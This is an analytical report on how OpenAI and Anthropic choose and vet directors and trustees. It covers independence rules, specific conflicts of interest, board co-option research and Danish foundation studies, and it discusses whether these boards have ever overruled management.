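A nominating committee usually starts by comparing the skills its board has with those the company needs. If nobody on the board can read complicated accounts, for example, the committee looks for someone who can. It then interviews candidates to find out whether their experience is as relevant as it looks on paper.

Promising candidates fill in a long questionnaire from the company's lawyers. It covers their jobs, directorships and investments, their relatives' employers, and any money they or their businesses receive from the company or its competitors. It often ends with a general question about anything that could cause embarrassment if it became public. Because candidates may forget or conceal things, the company also hires investigators to search court records, regulators' files and old news coverage. Committee members phone the candidate's former colleagues,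 preferably including some the candidate did not suggest.

The board then decides whether the candidate is independent. It can reject someone over a conflict, or appoint them on condition that they sell an investment, give up another post or stay out of certain decisions. A listed company must publish the main facts. Directors normally answer the questionnaire again every year, because a harmless investment can become a conflict when the company enters a new business.

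When OpenAI appointed three directors in March 2024, it listed their other posts. Sue Desmond-Hellmann was on the board of the drug company Pfizer, Fidji Simo was on Shopify's, and Nicole Seligman was on three boards, including that of Paramount Global. Paramount owns films and television programmes, so it might well disagree with an AI developer about copyright. OpenAI did not say whether it had considered this possible conflict or whether anyone had investigated the candidates.

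In its S-1, Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested", a standard it does not apply to the directors they elect. In its announcements, Anthropic does not say whether the trustees investigate board candidates themselves or rely on company staff. If staff do the work, management could influence what the trustees learn about the people who will supervise it.

Anthropic's listing made it subject to stricter disclosure rules. A company selling shares to the public must name the directors it considers independent. It must also disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director or close relative has a material interest. For each director, it must report five years of jobs and listed-company directorships, and ten years of certain bankruptcies, convictions and regulatory penalties. OpenAI would have to publish the same information if it went public.

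### The tests for independence

Several definitions of independence apply to the two companies. The table gives the main ones.

| Test | What prevents a director from counting as independent | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| US tax return for charities (Form 990) | Pay as an employee of the charity or a related organisation; more than $10,000 as a contractor; a reportable deal with the charity, including one involving a relative | The OpenAI Foundation |
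| OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general | Employment, or any relationship that OpenAI Group's board thinks could compromise judgement | OpenAI Group |
| Nasdaq's general test | Employment by the company in the past three years; more than $120,000 from it in any 12 months of that period, not counting directors' fees; a senior position in a business that pays or receives too much (see below) | Anthropic |
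| Nasdaq's extra test for audit committees | Any consulting or advisory fee from the company; being an affiliate of the company | Anthropic's audit committee |

The tax form requires a charity to report how many of its directors are independent, but does not bar the others from serving. Tax law does penalize self-dealing. Insiders who take more from a public charity than they give in return must repay the excess and pay a 25% tax on it, which rises to 200% if they do not repay in time. A board gets some legal protection if directors without a conflict compare the deal with similar ones, approve it and record their reasons at the time.

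Nasdaq's limit on business dealings is 5% of the recipient's yearly revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. It applies if the director is an executive, a partner or a controlling shareholder of the other business. Suppose Vas Narasimhan's company, Novartis, paid Anthropic a hypothetical $200 million a year to use Claude. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Mowshowitz. Five per cent of that is $840 million, so Narasimhan could still count as independent. The New York Stock Exchange has a stricter limit of 2% or $1 million, but the hypothetical payment would fall below that too.

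These percentages exclude almost nobody at very large companies. Most old ties don't count either. Chris Liddell was once chief financial officer of Microsoft, which now owns Anthropic shares, but only a current position there would count. Owning shares doesn't by itself disqualify a director under Nasdaq's rules. An investor such as Yasmin Razavi could qualify as an independent director, even though Anthropic would not accept someone with her firm's stake as a trustee. The board must still decide whether a tie that passes the numerical tests would interfere with a director's judgement, so much depends on the board's honesty.

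Most listed companies must have a majority of independent directors, and independent directors must oversee pay and nominations. Anthropic is exempt from these requirements as a controlled company. If OpenAI lists, it would probably be exempt too because of the Foundation's power over its board. But OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general would still require an independent majority and an independent nominating committee.

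The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the outside auditor. Anthropic needs at least three independent directors on it, although Nasdaq gives a newly listed company up to a year to fill the places. If no shareholder-elected director qualifies, the Trust's three remaining directors must all serve on the committee, or the trustees must fill the seat that Jay Kreps left empty.

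### How recusal works at OpenAI

OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024 but did not publish the text. In earlier tax filings, OpenAI had said it would provide the policy to anyone who asked, but it refused a request from Wired, the magazine reported in January 2024. The company said that since 2022 it had followed industry practice by not distributing internal documents other than its financial statements.

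The US tax authority offers charities a model conflict-of-interest policy that shows how these rules usually work. A director who may have a conflict over a proposed deal tells the board the facts and leaves the room while the others decide whether the conflict is real. If it is, they look for a better deal elsewhere. They may approve the original deal only if a majority of the directors without a conflict finds it fair and in the charity's interest. The minutes record who disclosed what, who took part in the discussion and how they voted. Every director signs a statement each year agreeing to follow the policy.

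This is broader than OpenAI's 2019 rule, which barred directors with a stake in OpenAI from some votes but did not cover their stakes in other companies.

Recusal suits a single deal with a clear beginning and end. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman had recused himself from OpenAI's talks to buy electricity from Helion, a nuclear fusion company he chaired and had invested in. But OpenAI's negotiators still worked for him and knew which outcome would benefit him financially.

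Recusal works less well when a director's other business overlaps with much of what the company does. Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, David Vélez and Robin Vince all run businesses that use OpenAI's models. If all four withdrew from a decision about prices for business customers, five of OpenAI Group's nine directors would remain, including Altman, the chief executive. Frequent recusals would give him more weight on the board that supervises him. If directors withdraw only when a decision directly affects their own company, they still hear a great deal about the plans of a supplier or competitor, and they cannot forget it when they return to their main job.

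Recusal may not be enough if a candidate is also a director or officer of a direct competitor. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, generally bars a person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at once, unless their competing sales are small. A director who breaks that rule has to give up one of the posts.

### Directors with other AI businesses

Taylor had a visible conflict of interest when he joined OpenAI's board in November 2023. He had announced in February 2023 that he was starting an AI company with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive. The company, Sierra, launched in February 2024 and builds AI agents that deal with other companies' customers. Sierra buys models from OpenAI, which also sells businesses tools for building agents. Taylor reportedly agreed to recuse himself where the two companies' interests overlapped.

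A basic check would have found Bret Taylor's startup, Sierra, and the people choosing OpenAI's directors during the crisis almost certainly knew about it. They needed someone both sides trusted, and they may have expected him to stay only until things calmed down. Three years later he still chairs the board, and the two companies' businesses overlap more as OpenAI has moved further into business software. The board should sensibly review each year whether recusal, which suited a small startup, still works. OpenAI has not published which decisions Taylor has stayed out of, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the chair's work he gives up.

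D'Angelo's conflict developed after he became a director in 2018. His company, Quora, opened its chatbot service Poe to the public in early 2023. Poe lets users chat with models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and build their own bots. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI announced a similar feature for building custom versions of ChatGPT. Eleven days later D'Angelo and three other directors dismissed Altman, and some commentators suggested that D'Angelo was protecting Poe. No evidence has emerged for this, and WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a loss of trust. But an obvious conflict makes a director easy to discredit, even when it does not affect the decision.

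D'Angelo's product Poe did not exist in 2018, so no check then could have found it, but a yearly questionnaire in 2023 should have. Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023 because of Inflection, while D'Angelo stayed. There is a reasonable case for treating them differently, since Inflection trained its own models and Poe mostly resold other developers' models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI has not publicly explained why it allowed one and not the other.

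Adebayo Ogunlesi's business interests were part of the reason OpenAI wanted him on its board. In September 2024, four months before he joined, his firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, and its owner, BlackRock, announced a partnership with Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX to finance data centres and energy for AI. OpenAI needs a lot of both, so his firm could be the other party to some of its largest contracts. Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, joined the partnership in March 2025. That October, the partnership agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers in a deal worth about $40 billion.

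Vetting would have easily found the original partnership, but not xAI's later part in it. OpenAI has not said which decisions Ogunlesi stays out of. Nasdaq's test would not help much even if it applied to him. BlackRock's revenue was about $20 billion in 2024, so OpenAI could have paid it $1 billion in a year without crossing the 5% line. Payments to a data-centre company that BlackRock's funds own might not count unless Ogunlesi were also an executive, partner or controlling shareholder there. A rule requiring him to leave the meeting whenever OpenAI discusses a deal with such a company would guard against conflicts better than the percentage test.

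Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board in May 2026. He stepped down "presumably due to a conflict of interest", according to loops, but this is a guess and suggests that Kreps's announcement did not mention one. Palazzolo's organisation chart, *Anthropic*, last updated on 18 May, still listed him as a director and as chief executive of Confluent.

Kreps may have left Anthropic's board because of Confluent's sale. IBM agreed to buy Confluent in December 2025, and IBM sells its own AI models to businesses as well as working with Anthropic. As a Confluent executive, Kreps would then answer to a company that competes with Anthropic in some markets. If that was the reason, the Trust could not have foreseen it when it elected him in May 2024. To handle such a conflict, directors would have to report changes of employer promptly and resign if recusal was not enough. It is also possible that Anthropic's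 plans for business software had begun to overlap with Confluent's, or that Kreps simply wanted to leave after two years.

### Larry Summers and Jeffrey Epstein

Summers resigned over his past conduct, not a business interest. On 12 November 2025, a committee of the US House of Representatives released thousands of documents from the estate of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting a minor for prostitution and died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges. The documents showed that Summers had exchanged friendly messages with Epstein until shortly before Epstein's 2019 arrest, and had asked him for advice about pursuing a woman. Summers said he was ashamed of his actions and would step back from public commitments. He left OpenAI's board on 19 November.

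An investigator could not have read the private messages in 2023, but a brief search of newspaper archives would have revealed the relationship. In spring 2023, more than six months before Summers joined the board, the Wall Street Journal reported that he had kept meeting Epstein after the conviction and had sought money from him for a project run by Summers's wife. A spokesperson said at the time that Summers deeply regretted the contact.

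The people who chose Summers in a few hours during the crisis may have known about Epstein and decided that Summers's public regret was enough. The next two years are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's board could have asked Summers for a full account of the relationship, including anything that might still come out. The other directors could have used a frank answer to decide whether he should stay before Congress forced them to, and they would have had good reason to remove him if he gave a false one.

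OpenAI has never described any such conversation. Disclosure rules for listed companies would not have required one, because they cover a director's own legal troubles, not friendships with criminals. Only the general question at the end of the questionnaire, or a thorough reference check, is likely to reveal such a friendship.

### Anthropic's trustees and their other ties

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's conflict arose from a job he took after becoming a trustee. He joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. While he was a trustee, the Trust elected two directors, Liddell and Narasimhan, and one trustee, Ben Bernanke. Bernanke was appointed on 9 July, and news of Cuéllar's move came on 4 August.

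Neither Anthropic nor Cuéllar appears to have said when they began discussing the job. If they began before July, Cuéllar should have stayed out of the Bernanke decision, because someone hoping to work for management has a reason to choose trustees management will like. If they began later, there was no conflict during the vote. Leaving the Trust prevented any later conflict but could not settle doubts about earlier votes.

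The job offer did not exist in January, so a background check then could not have detected it. Independence tests would also have missed it, because they cover only past and present employment. Under Nasdaq's rules, Cuéllar would have to wait three years after leaving his job at Anthropic before he could count as an independent director there, but an independent director can join management without a waiting period. Fidji Simo made a similar move from OpenAI's board to its management.

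The US government has a better rule for senior officials, who must report talks about an outside job within three days of starting them and stay out of matters affecting the prospective employer. The Trust could copy this rule, and could also bar trustees from working for Anthropic for a year or two after they leave. If the Trust already had such a waiting period, it evidently did not stop Cuéllar. A ban would discourage some good candidates, but it would also remove one reason for trustees to please the company.

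Christopher Stubbs, a member of the Trust, is a professor at Harvard, one of Anthropic's customers. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had been senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped secure access to Claude and other models for faculty members and helped write guidance on using them. Harvard announced on 1 October that he was leaving that role, less than three weeks before Anthropic named him a trustee. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI.

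Anthropic almost certainly knew about this tie, since it was the supplier. Stubbs removed the most obvious problem by giving up the adviser's post, though neither institution has said that this was why he left. His committee seat is still a conflict, mainly for Harvard. If the committee discusses whether to keep buying Claude, Stubbs should leave the room.

The money involved is tiny for Anthropic. Harvard announced $150 million for research in September 2026. Its schools directly receive $100 million, and the other $50 million covers research priorities and computing, including commercial AI models. If Harvard spent the full $50 million on Claude, that would equal 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter. Cuéllar had a tie to the same customer while he was a trustee, because he sits on the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body.

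A larger conflict could come from Anthropic's charitable giving. Kahn reports that its Public Benefit Fund will donate to philanthropic organisations. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL gave before the listing, the fund's 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion. Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, runs a health charity that the fund might reasonably support, though nothing public suggests that it has. Even a trustee with no equity could gain a great deal through their charity by staying on good terms with the company. The Trust could prevent this by making trustees' organisations ineligible for the fund's grants.

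Some attachments are not financial. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, it quoted Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who were leaving the Trust, praising the seriousness and commitment of the company's leaders. That praise may have been deserved, but reviewers can't tell from a questionnaire whether a trustee admires managers for behaving well or overlooks their bad behaviour out of admiration.

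### Can a board have experts without conflicts?

People who understand advanced AI have usually worked for an AI company, advised one or taken its money. In 2017, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. The field has grown since then, but such ties remain. Christiano has now worked for OpenAI, been an Anthropic trustee and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

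Boards can't rely on universities for experts without ties to AI companies either. Douglas Finkbeiner, who succeeded Stubbs as Harvard's AI adviser, spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic, according to The Harvard Crimson. Harvard has a programme that encourages professors to keep links with industry, and two of its first three members work in AI, one for OpenAI and the other for Google. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for developers, including OpenAI.

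Anthropic, by contrast, has mostly chosen directors and trustees with long careers outside AI. When Kreps joined its board in 2024, Anthropic announced that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser specialised in AI policy, while Kreps had built a data software company. Executives without a background in AI may not notice when a safety test is too easy, and may have to trust managers who tell them it is hard. They are also increasingly likely to have commercial ties to AI companies, because nearly every large company now buys AI. Vélez and Vince both came to OpenAI from banks that were its customers.

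Few experts have no ties, so boards have to decide which ties matter most. A former employee may still have friends at the company and sympathy for it, but no longer earns money from it unless they kept shares. A director whose business sells to the company or competes with it can continue to gain from the board's decisions, so that tie deserves stricter treatment, even if the director is an expert. By this standard, Christiano's former job at OpenAI is less troubling than Taylor's current one at Sierra.

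A board can also get expertise without giving every expert a vote. It can hire its own technical staff, pay outside researchers to check a safety test, or invite specialists as observers, as OpenAI Group does with Kolter and Christiano. But advisers are easier to ignore than directors, and someone with a vote still has to understand their advice. Having more than one specialist also helps when one has a conflict of interest. If Kolter had to withdraw from a discussion of Gray Swan's work, Christiano could still question OpenAI's researchers about it.

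## Which methods have restored trust or produced independent boards?

Investors trust OpenAI and Anthropic with enormous sums, but neither company has publicly shown that its way of choosing directors produces a board willing to overrule management. A company can regain trust even as its board becomes less independent. In November 2023, OpenAI calmed its staff by replacing directors who had dismissed Sam Altman with people he was willing to accept. This quickly restored confidence, but it also showed later directors that they could lose their seats if they dismissed him.

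### Whose trust, and what would show its return

Employees show trust by staying and by taking problems to the board instead of to a journalist or a rival. By that test, OpenAI regained the trust of most of its employees within days. But safety staff have continued to leave, which is a worse sign because they were among the people best able to judge whether the company kept its promises.

Both companies have raised plenty of money without giving investors much say over directors. This shows that investors expect good returns, but it isn't clear evidence that they trust the boards, since some may have welcomed a board that seemed unlikely to interfere.

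The attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure only with written conditions and regular meetings, which suggests they didn't want to rely on the company's word.

The public's trust is the hardest to observe, and companies often try to win it with well-known names. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee a deliberate signal. Anthropic pays trustees only for their time, so Bernanke, a Nobel laureate, has little to gain from the post and could damage his reputation if the Long-Term Benefit Trust turns out to be a sham. That is a reason to take the signal seriously, but it is stronger evidence of what Bernanke expects than of what the trustees can do.

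Accounting researchers have found a better measure of trust, which is how much a company's share price rises when it reports higher profits than expected. A smaller rise suggests that investors put less faith in the figures. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) describes a study of companies that had to make material corrections to their accounts. The price response to a given profit surprise fell by 56%, from about 3.3 in the five quarters before the companies announced the corrections to an average of 1.45 in the eleven quarters after. The drop was largest in the first year and smallest in the third.

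Researchers can now apply this test to Anthropic's profits, but not to its statements about safety. A rough equivalent for safety would be to check whether customers and regulators ask for fewer outside tests when a developer tells them a model is safe.

### Boards rebuilt after a scandal

Changing the board after a scandal seems to help, but it does not convince everyone. Farber (2005), in *Restoring trust after fraud*, studied 87 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had identified as manipulating their accounts, and compared them with similar companies. In the year before detection, the fraud companies had fewer outside directors and fewer financial experts on their audit committees, and their chief executives more often chaired the board too. Three years after detection, they had about as many outside directors as the other companies, and their audit committees met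 more often.

The number of analysts following the companies did not rise, and neither did the holdings of large institutions, which Farber reads as a sign that the companies still lacked credibility. But companies that improved their governance had better share price performance, even after Farber allowed for their profits, so some investors evidently valued the changes.

*Governance and performance changes after accusations of corporate fraud*, a study of US companies accused of fraud or regulatory violations between 1978 and 2001, gives more reason for optimism. The accused companies added outside directors, and their long-run performance then matched that of similar companies that had not been accused. The study concludes that better controls help repair a reputation. Matching performance is weak evidence of that, because a company can sell good products while people doubt its accounts.

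*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) gives a reason for caution about outside directors in general. The study compared 159 US companies that had corrected their earnings with 159 others of similar size in the same industries. Whether a company had corrected its earnings was unrelated to the independence of its board or audit committee.

OpenAI's board has changed in much the same way as the boards in Farber's sample. Before the crisis, three of its six directors were employees, and now only one of OpenAI Group's nine is. But the comparison is limited, because OpenAI's crisis was about whether the chief executive had been honest with the board, not about false accounts, and no analysts followed the company. If the research applies to OpenAI at all, it suggests that a respectable new board will satisfy many people fairly soon, and that those who look most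 closely will take longer.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

One explanation for the weak results on independence is that many independent directors owe their seats to the person they supervise. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call a director "co-opted" if he or she joined after the chief executive took office. Their measure is a simple fraction:

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office / board size

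"Co-opted Boards" measured co-option, the share of directors appointed after the chief executive took office, at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, from 1996 to 2010. The average was 0.47. A poor share price made chief executives more likely to lose their jobs, but this link weakened by almost two-thirds when co-option rose one standard deviation, or 0.32, above its average. On a fully co-opted board, the link nearly vanished. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more, without their pay depending more on results. The share of independent directors made little difference to any of these findings.

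Weak companies might simply have both long-serving chief executives and passive boards. To test for this, Coles and colleagues used stock exchange rules adopted after 2002 that required a majority of independent directors. Companies without that majority had to appoint new independent directors, which raised co-option for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's wishes. The results mostly held up. However, the study counts any chief executive who left before age 60 as dismissed, which must misclassify some of them.

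The table shows the measure for the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman became chief executive in 2019, and Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began in 2021. The count leaves out Altman, who was a director before 2019, and assumes that both Amodeis have been on Anthropic's board from the start.

| Board | Appointed after the chief executive | Board size | Co-option | Share who are independent and predate the chief executive |
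|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | 7 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 9 | 11 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Average in Coles and colleagues | – | 9.6 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Adam D'Angelo, who joined in 2018, is the only outside director at either company whose term began before the chief executive's. OpenAI Group's co-option remains above average under other ways of counting. If Altman's return to the board in 2024 counts as a new appointment, it is 0.89. If his term as chief executive restarts with his return in November 2023, it is 0.67, because Bret Taylor joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

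OpenAI Group's co-option figure of 0.78 is almost exactly one standard deviation above the average, the level at which Coles and colleagues found the large drop. Co-option usually rises the longer a chief executive stays, but Altman's seven years are close to their sample's average of eight, so his tenure doesn't explain the high figure. It is high mainly because directors who tried to remove him had to leave. The research describes averages at listed companies, where poor performance meant a falling share price, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's board is two-thirds less likely to dismiss him for poor performance.

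Anthropic's figure is much less informative. No outside director can have joined before a chief executive who was there from the start, so any company still run by its founder will score badly. The measure also rests on the assumption that the chief executive influences appointments. At Anthropic, the Trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and only the Trust can freely remove them. If those three don't count as co-opted, the figure falls from 0.67 to 0.17, because only Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected, still counts.

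The lower figure assumes that the trustees choose without help from management, which outsiders can't confirm. Anthropic says the Trust appointed Narasimhan, but that doesn't show who first suggested him. The company also has a say in who becomes a trustee, but applying the measure to the trustees would not show how much. All four would score 1.0 because they took office after Amodei did, but any other trustees would have scored the same.

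Management also has a formal way to resist one of the Trust's choices. According to a TechCrunch report that the Chinese news site ifeng summarised in October 2026, one of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trustees fill that seat, or remove its holder without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees, who otherwise have no special vote on directors.

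The trustees need that seat for a majority, and Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. If they wanted a majority prepared to dismiss her brother, Dario, she would be among the first to consider the candidate who would complete it. If the committee refused the candidate, the trustees would have to persuade staff who work for Dario.

Co-option has become a common measure in newer research, as *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* (Hasan and Miah, 2024) describes, and some of that research favors co-opted boards. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds that they promote innovation because managers who worry less about losing their jobs can take more risks. That might appeal to a company that depends on research. It is less reassuring in AI, where critics worry that managers already take too many risks with other people's safety, and patent counts do not measure any resulting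 harm.

Researchers disagree about whether co-opted boards also build defences against takeovers. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that they do, but other researchers have found fewer defences at such companies, perhaps because a chief executive with a friendly board needs them less. Anthropic's defences, which include its founders' voting share and its plan for staggered terms, come from its charter and are meant to protect its mission, so they don't settle the question.

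### How far a foundation should stand from its company

Denmark is the closest thing to a large test of nonprofit control. Nonprofit foundations there control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, including the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Most of the foundations' boards elect their own successors, nobody else can remove the directors, and the directors' pay does not depend on profits. Earlier studies found these companies about as profitable as others, although economists would expect them to do badly.

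In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) studied 110 foundation-owned companies using data from 2003 to 2008. They scored each foundation on features that might help its directors judge the company with detachment. A foundation got one point each for sharing no more than two directors with the company, having separate offices, owning more than one company, and having a general charitable purpose in its charter. It got another point if the company had outside shareholders, whether or not its shares traded publicly.

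Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, where the average was 5%. Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, against 3.8% for the rest, though the difference weakened when Hansmann and Thomsen accounted for the other features. Each point was also associated with 1.6 times the odds that the chief executive would change in a given year, and the link seemed stronger when profits were low. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if boards were willing to replace weak managers, but the data do not separate dismissals from retirements.

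A foundation's score in 1998 predicted its company's profits several years later, but profits in 1998 did not predict a higher score. This is evidence against the possibility that profitable companies can simply afford more elaborate governance. However, the effect disappeared when Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time. Few of the foundations changed much in those years, so this test had little change to measure, and the evidence for a causal effect remains suggestive.

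Companies did best when some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. They did worse than average when the overlap was larger or when there was none. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared directors keep a foundation informed without making it supervise itself. Only about 7% of the companies, roughly eight firms, had no overlap, so the evidence against complete separation comes from very few cases.

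Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors (82%) also sit on OpenAI Group's board, far above the Danish optimum. An overlap below a quarter would allow at most two directors to serve on both. The attorneys general required at least two directors to serve only on the Foundation's board, which allows the other nine to serve on both. Danish law has moved away from overlapping boards. It once required more than half of the directors of certain bank-owning foundations to sit on the bank's board. The legislature dropped that rule after several of those banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and a later rule requires industrial foundations to avoid a majority overlap or explain why they have one.

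None of the trustees of Anthropic's Trust sit on the company's board, so the Trust's more likely weakness is that they know too little about the company. They could learn more by meeting often with the directors they elected, without any trustee joining the board.

The Danish findings concern profit, and a board that protects profit well may be no better at stopping a dangerous product. A more basic difference is that a Danish founder usually hands the company to a foundation at the end of his working life, while founders still run OpenAI and Anthropic. Hansmann and Thomsen think the Danish foundations' directors perform well partly because they feel loyal to what the founder built. They protect his wishes from later managers. At OpenAI and Anthropic, directors loyal to the founders would be loyal to the people they are supposed to supervise.

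### When boards have refused management something

The best evidence of a board's independence would be that it blocked something management wanted and made the decision last. Few public cases since 2023 come close to this.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Did management disagree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI's old board | Dismissed Altman | Yes | Reversed within five days |
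| November 2023 | The same directors, as they left | Refused Altman a board seat and a statement clearing him | Yes | He regained the seat in March 2024 |
| By May 2026 | OpenAI's safety committee | Formally asked for two delays; its questions held up other models | Unclear | Zico Kolter testified that the company did not push back |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview | No sign of it | A model of the same class went on general release in June |

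The committee's delays are the strongest case from the period after the crisis, because Kolter described them under oath and they concerned specific models. But nobody has said whether executives wanted to go ahead, and if they were already uneasy about doing so, the committee did not overrule them.

Mythos belongs to a class of models much more powerful than Anthropic's earlier ones. The company initially considered this class too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security weaknesses. In April 2026 it gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that on 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, while keeping Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its stock market listing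 just over a week earlier. The timing may look suspicious, but the two months between the releases were also long enough to improve safeguards.

The trustees may well have had a part in the limited release. Anthropic's safety policy has provided for them to see reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company goes ahead, which gives them a chance to object. But even if they argued for restricting Mythos, management was willing to do so and defended the decision in public. The case therefore shows that Anthropic can hold back a valuable product, but not that the Trust could have made it do so.

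The listing was another test of the board's independence. Under Delaware law, a company's board must approve changes to its charter before shareholders vote on them. The new charter gave seven founders 50.1% of the general vote. The Trust's three directors, who made up half of the board, either supported the change or failed to stop it. They may have had good reasons, since the founders' votes also protect the company from shareholders who care only about profit. Still, management had a large personal interest in the decision and got what it wanted.

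The boards may be active even though their public record is short. A board's most effective influence leaves little trace, because an executive who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. An outsider would therefore see no vetoes whether the board was formidable or useless. Directors must also keep business secrets, and both they and executives have reasons to describe a disagreement as a friendly discussion. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

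Both companies could make their boards easier to judge by publishing a record of safety decisions after a delay of perhaps a year, which would protect most commercial secrets. The record could list what management first proposed, what the board or committee asked for, and how long any release waited. Readers could then tell whether the board or committee had refused a proposal or only made a polite request.

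### How scholars see Anthropic's listing

Scholars have so far found Anthropic's arrangement more interesting than convincing. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that it was "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we’ve seen", but stressed how much depends on the trustees' character. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the Trust, wrote in 2023 that Anthropic, now worth more than a trillion dollars, saw it as "a kind of modest experiment".

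Two weeks after Anthropic filed publicly for its listing, Frazier discussed the filing with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies unequal voting rights and companies that promise to serve people besides their shareholders. *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) considers what would make a commitment to safety last even when it conflicts sharply with profit. Anthropic's arrangement will face that test only if caution becomes expensive. So far, investors have been eager to buy, the company has plenty of cash, and a reputation for caution probably helps it win customers.

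Aprill's judgement of OpenAI is also mixed. She thinks its settlement with the attorneys general protects the mission better than the earlier plan, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. Jesse Fried, by contrast, preferred Anthropic's design before the listing because shareholders could override the Trust. Scholars can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same power, depending on whether they worry most about reckless guardians or about profit.

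### Other ways to choose directors

The easiest reform would be to publish selection criteria before each search. A company could list the skills it needs and the business ties it will not accept, then report afterwards how many people it considered and who first suggested the person it chose. Reporting who made the suggestion would be especially useful, because it would replace the crude assumption in the co-option measure with a record of where each candidate came from. The strongest objection is that the same people would still choose the directors, and they could write the criteria to fit a candidate they already had in mind.

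An AI company could let an outside institution, such as a scientific academy or a consumer group, appoint one or two of its directors. Neither management nor the sitting board would have a say over those directors. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882. The academy can pick sensible people to own a brewery without special knowledge of beer, but overseeing advanced AI requires expertise, and many institutions that have it buy from AI companies or take their money. The company would also have to decide which institution to trust, which would give it indirect influence over the appointments.

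Employees could elect some of the directors. They are more likely than outsiders to know if managers rushed a safety test, and Danish law lets ordinary employees elect a third of a foundation's board. Employees had used this right in only 21% of the foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen studied, and the share of employee directors had no clear effect on profits. Draheim and Franke (2017) found in *Foundation owned firms* that foundation-owned companies in Germany were more labour-intensive than similar companies. They had expected employees and others to have more influence where no owner is waiting for the profits.

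Employee directors would probably be good at protecting jobs and reporting problems, but it is much more doubtful that they would restrain a popular chief executive. OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with Altman in 2023, when many were about to sell shares. A secret ballot and a seat reserved for safety researchers would help, but those researchers would still depend on management for pay and promotion.

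Campaigners who object to OpenAI's overlapping boards want a fully separate nonprofit. Its directors would have no duty to the company's shareholders and would not be judging their own decisions. This change would do the most to make the Foundation's existing powers usable. The strongest objection is that separate directors may know too little to use those powers well. The Danish results for foundations that share no directors with their companies give this objection some support.

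OpenAI's two observers, Kolter and Paul Christiano, are already a partial answer, because they can learn what OpenAI Group's directors know without sharing responsibility for the company's decisions. The Foundation could make most of its board members observers and hire technical staff to help them. But staff could also make the board less independent of the company. In the Danish data, companies whose foundations had a full-time chief executive were less profitable, and Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that such a person may come to identify with the company and lead the foundation's board to do the same.
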